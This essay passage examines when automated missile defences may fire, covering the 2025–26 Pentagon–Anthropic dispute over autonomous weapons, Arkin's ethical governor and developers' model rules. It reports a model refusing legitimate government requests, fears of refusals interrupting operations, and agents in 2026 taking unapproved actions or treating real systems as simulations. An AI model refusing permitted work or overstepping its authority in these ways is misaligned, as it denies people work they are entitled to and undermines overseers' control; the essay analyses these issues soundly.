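The permission might cover one engagement and then lapse until an officer renewed it. A system that fired under these conditions would not be exceeding its limit, because the exception would be part of the limit. Commanders could test the exception against recorded air traffic and warn pilots about it. If a shot went wrong, investigators would know who had approved the conditions.

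The sensors have to be independent, because the Patriot units that reported the same false missile in 2003 only reinforced one another's mistake. Missing information must also count against firing. If the feed of civilian flights fails, an empty list should not satisfy the condition that no flight is due.

After each use, reviewers should examine successful shots as well as failures, since a battery can destroy a real missile on poor evidence. They would also need records of times when the system held fire because one condition was missing. Without these records, commanders would learn about every needless shot but very few needless refusals. Commanders would face pressure to add an exception after each attack that got through, so reviewers should be able to remove exceptions too.

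The main objection to written exceptions is that nobody can foresee every emergency. A new type of drone might fail the speed condition, or the airport might stay open during a surprise attack. The system would then hold fire, and people might die because the list of exceptions didn't cover their case. Supporters of written exceptions have to accept this risk. Their best reply is that an open-ended permission to save lives would also allow the system to fire in every false alarm that nobody foresaw.

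### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Michael's objection to exceptions comes from his negotiations with the AI company Anthropic, which were partly about missile defence. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told the company in autumn 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

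#### What did Amodei say about the missiles?

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, describes a hypothetical question that Michael put to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in early December 2025. Michael asked whether, if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them, Anthropic would refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, while people familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence.

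The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* has a slightly different version, in which the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting was in January. A defence official characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called this account "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language it had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

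Michael later said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its red lines. As the district court quotes him, he did not specify that the exception concerned missile defence. Both accounts could therefore be partly true, if Anthropic had offered a standing exception for missiles and expected a call about other cases. No recording or transcript is public, so outsiders cannot settle the point.

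The evidence that Anthropic offered the exception is stronger. Michael himself said on a podcast in March that the company had answered the missile example with "we'll give you an exception for that", and had done the same for a drone swarm. He complained that this approach could not work because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

#### The Pentagon's argument

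A senior Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." If a new threat appeared during a war, commanders might have to negotiate with a supplier before using a tool they already had. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to giving any company a veto over military operations. A democratic argument also supports his position, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a private company.

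Michael also worried that the model might refuse. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that this fear grew after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, when Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. Michael imagined a guardrail or a refusal interrupting the next operation and leaving people at risk.

In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to correct the problem. A similar delay in missile defence could be fatal. Michael proposed using several suppliers on the same terms, which would help if one model refused, provided the military could switch to another in time.

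#### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly over reliability. In a January email, Amodei told Michael that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI work on drone footage, called Anthropic's red lines "reasonable". He said large language models were not ready for national security settings, and particularly not for fully autonomous weapons (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). He was judging the models of early 2026. Newer models may be more reliable, but that would have to be shown for the particular task, because skill at programming is poor evidence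 that a model can tell a jet from a missile.

The two sides were closer on weapons than their public statements suggested. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and Anthropic was willing to support missile defence. They still disagreed about who would decide the next case. Under the "all lawful uses" clause, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's directive would still have limited a weapon's authority. But the government can amend those rules without Anthropic's consent, which it would have needed to change the company's terms.

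Calling Anthropic would also have made no technical difference. The ban was a term of the contract, and the district court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Once the model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used it and could not shut it down. During a real attack, officers could have used Claude first and argued about the contract afterwards. Claude might still have refused because of its training, but that was a separate risk, and testing before deployment was the way to find it.

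#### The outcome so far

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the clause, and Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from defence contracts. On 4 March, the day the company received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The negotiations failed, and Anthropic sued.

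The courts have ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that nothing suggested the company would sabotage its models. It found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

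The appeals court used a broader definition of supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can pose such a risk even with good intentions, because it shapes each new version of its model through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive acts and did not extend to a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

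The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court did not appear to have decided by early December.

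Both sides have used the unpredictability of AI models to support their positions. Anthropic cites it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Judge Gregory Katsas raised it at the hearing in May as a reason the Pentagon might distrust Claude, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A model unpredictable enough to refuse a necessary shot could also recommend a wrong one.

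Neither court had to decide when an automated defence may fire, and other suppliers' contracts do not settle the question either. OpenAI said its own agreement with the Pentagon excluded using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, points out that OpenAI's only way to enforce this is to end the contract, and argues that Congress should write the rules instead. Legislation would at least be public, and would not change with the supplier. But like a contract, a law cannot be amended during an attack, so it would still need a quick way to add exceptions.

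### Letting a person override the machine's refusal

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a different division of authority in a 2007 design for armed robots. A component he calls an "ethical governor" checks each proposed shot against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if the shot breaks no prohibition and its orders require it to engage the target. Otherwise the governor blocks the shot, and only a human operator can override the block. The operator must explicitly accept responsibility for doing so, and the system records this.

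In the example of the sleeping building, the system would hold fire and alert the operator that it lacked approval for this kind of target. An officer who was sure the object was a missile could then accept responsibility and fire. The limit would not depend on the machine's assessment, and a person could still act in an unforeseen emergency. Investigators would know who had broken the limit and when.

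Arkin's design answers Michael's objection better than a list of exceptions does, provided somebody is at the console. If nobody responds, it does not protect the building. It is also of little use in a six-second engagement, because a confirmation made that quickly would be poor evidence of a considered decision.

An operator who has the same false information as the machine, as those who fired on the Tornado did, would probably accept responsibility and fire. The override protects best when an operator has doubts but would otherwise fire, because having to accept personal responsibility might make that operator wait a few seconds for a reply.

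The threat of punishment could also make an operator wait too long. Someone who expects a court-martial after a mistake but no punishment for holding fire has a personal reason to let an incoming missile through. Commanders could reduce this pressure by promising to judge an override on what the operator knew at the time, whatever the result. They would also have to examine refusals to override, or operators would learn that doing nothing was always safe for them.

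Some refusals should be harder to override than others. Requiring approval protects against mistakes, but an operator with better information may have good grounds to proceed without it. A ban on attacking an aircraft that the system has identified as an airliner protects people directly, and an operator who accepts responsibility for an unlawful attack does not make it lawful. A design based on Arkin's could let an operator acting alone override a refusal caused by a missing approval, but require a second officer's agreement, or a correction of the identification, before anyone could fire at an aircraft identified as an airliner.

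### What AI developers' own rules say

Companies that make general-purpose AI models have faced a similar question about software that sends messages, runs programs and handles accounts. Their published rules mostly require a model to stay within its authority, even if it concludes that going further would prevent harm.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to raise concerns, seek clarification or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. The constitution's absolute prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions and do not oblige it to stop others. Claude must never help with a biological attack, for example, but that does not permit it to do whatever might prevent one. Anthropic's reasons resemble the argument for holding a weapon to its limit. A model often lacks context and cannot easily verify what it is told, and someone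 may be trying to provoke it into a harmful intervention. Anthropic accepts that this caution will sometimes lead to worse outcomes.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, take a similar approach. They tell models to act within an agreed scope and not to take it upon themselves to enforce law or morality. If someone seems to be in immediate danger, the model should try to help within the conversation by giving safety information or urging the person to get help. It should not contact the authorities or take other outside action without the user's agreement.

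These rules do not transfer easily to air defence. When a chatbot declines a task, people can usually do it themselves, but if a missile defence declines to act, there may be nobody who can do so in time. The rules also let a model refuse some tasks it is authorised to do, which is the behaviour Michael feared. A developer whose model worked inside a defensive system would need to specify separately when the model must stay within its authority and when it must use that authority. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and leaves room for specialised models that do not fully fit it.

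Instructions to stay within a limit are also useful only if the model can correctly identify the limit. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported cases in which their AI agents misjudged what they were permitted to do. Some agents treated real computer systems as part of a simulation, while others took routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had approved.

An air defence that used such a model would therefore need a separate mechanism to enforce its limits, such as a launcher lock that opens only with an officer's approval or when preset conditions are met. The model could recommend a shot and explain why an exception should apply, but its conclusion that one applies should not be enough to open the lock.
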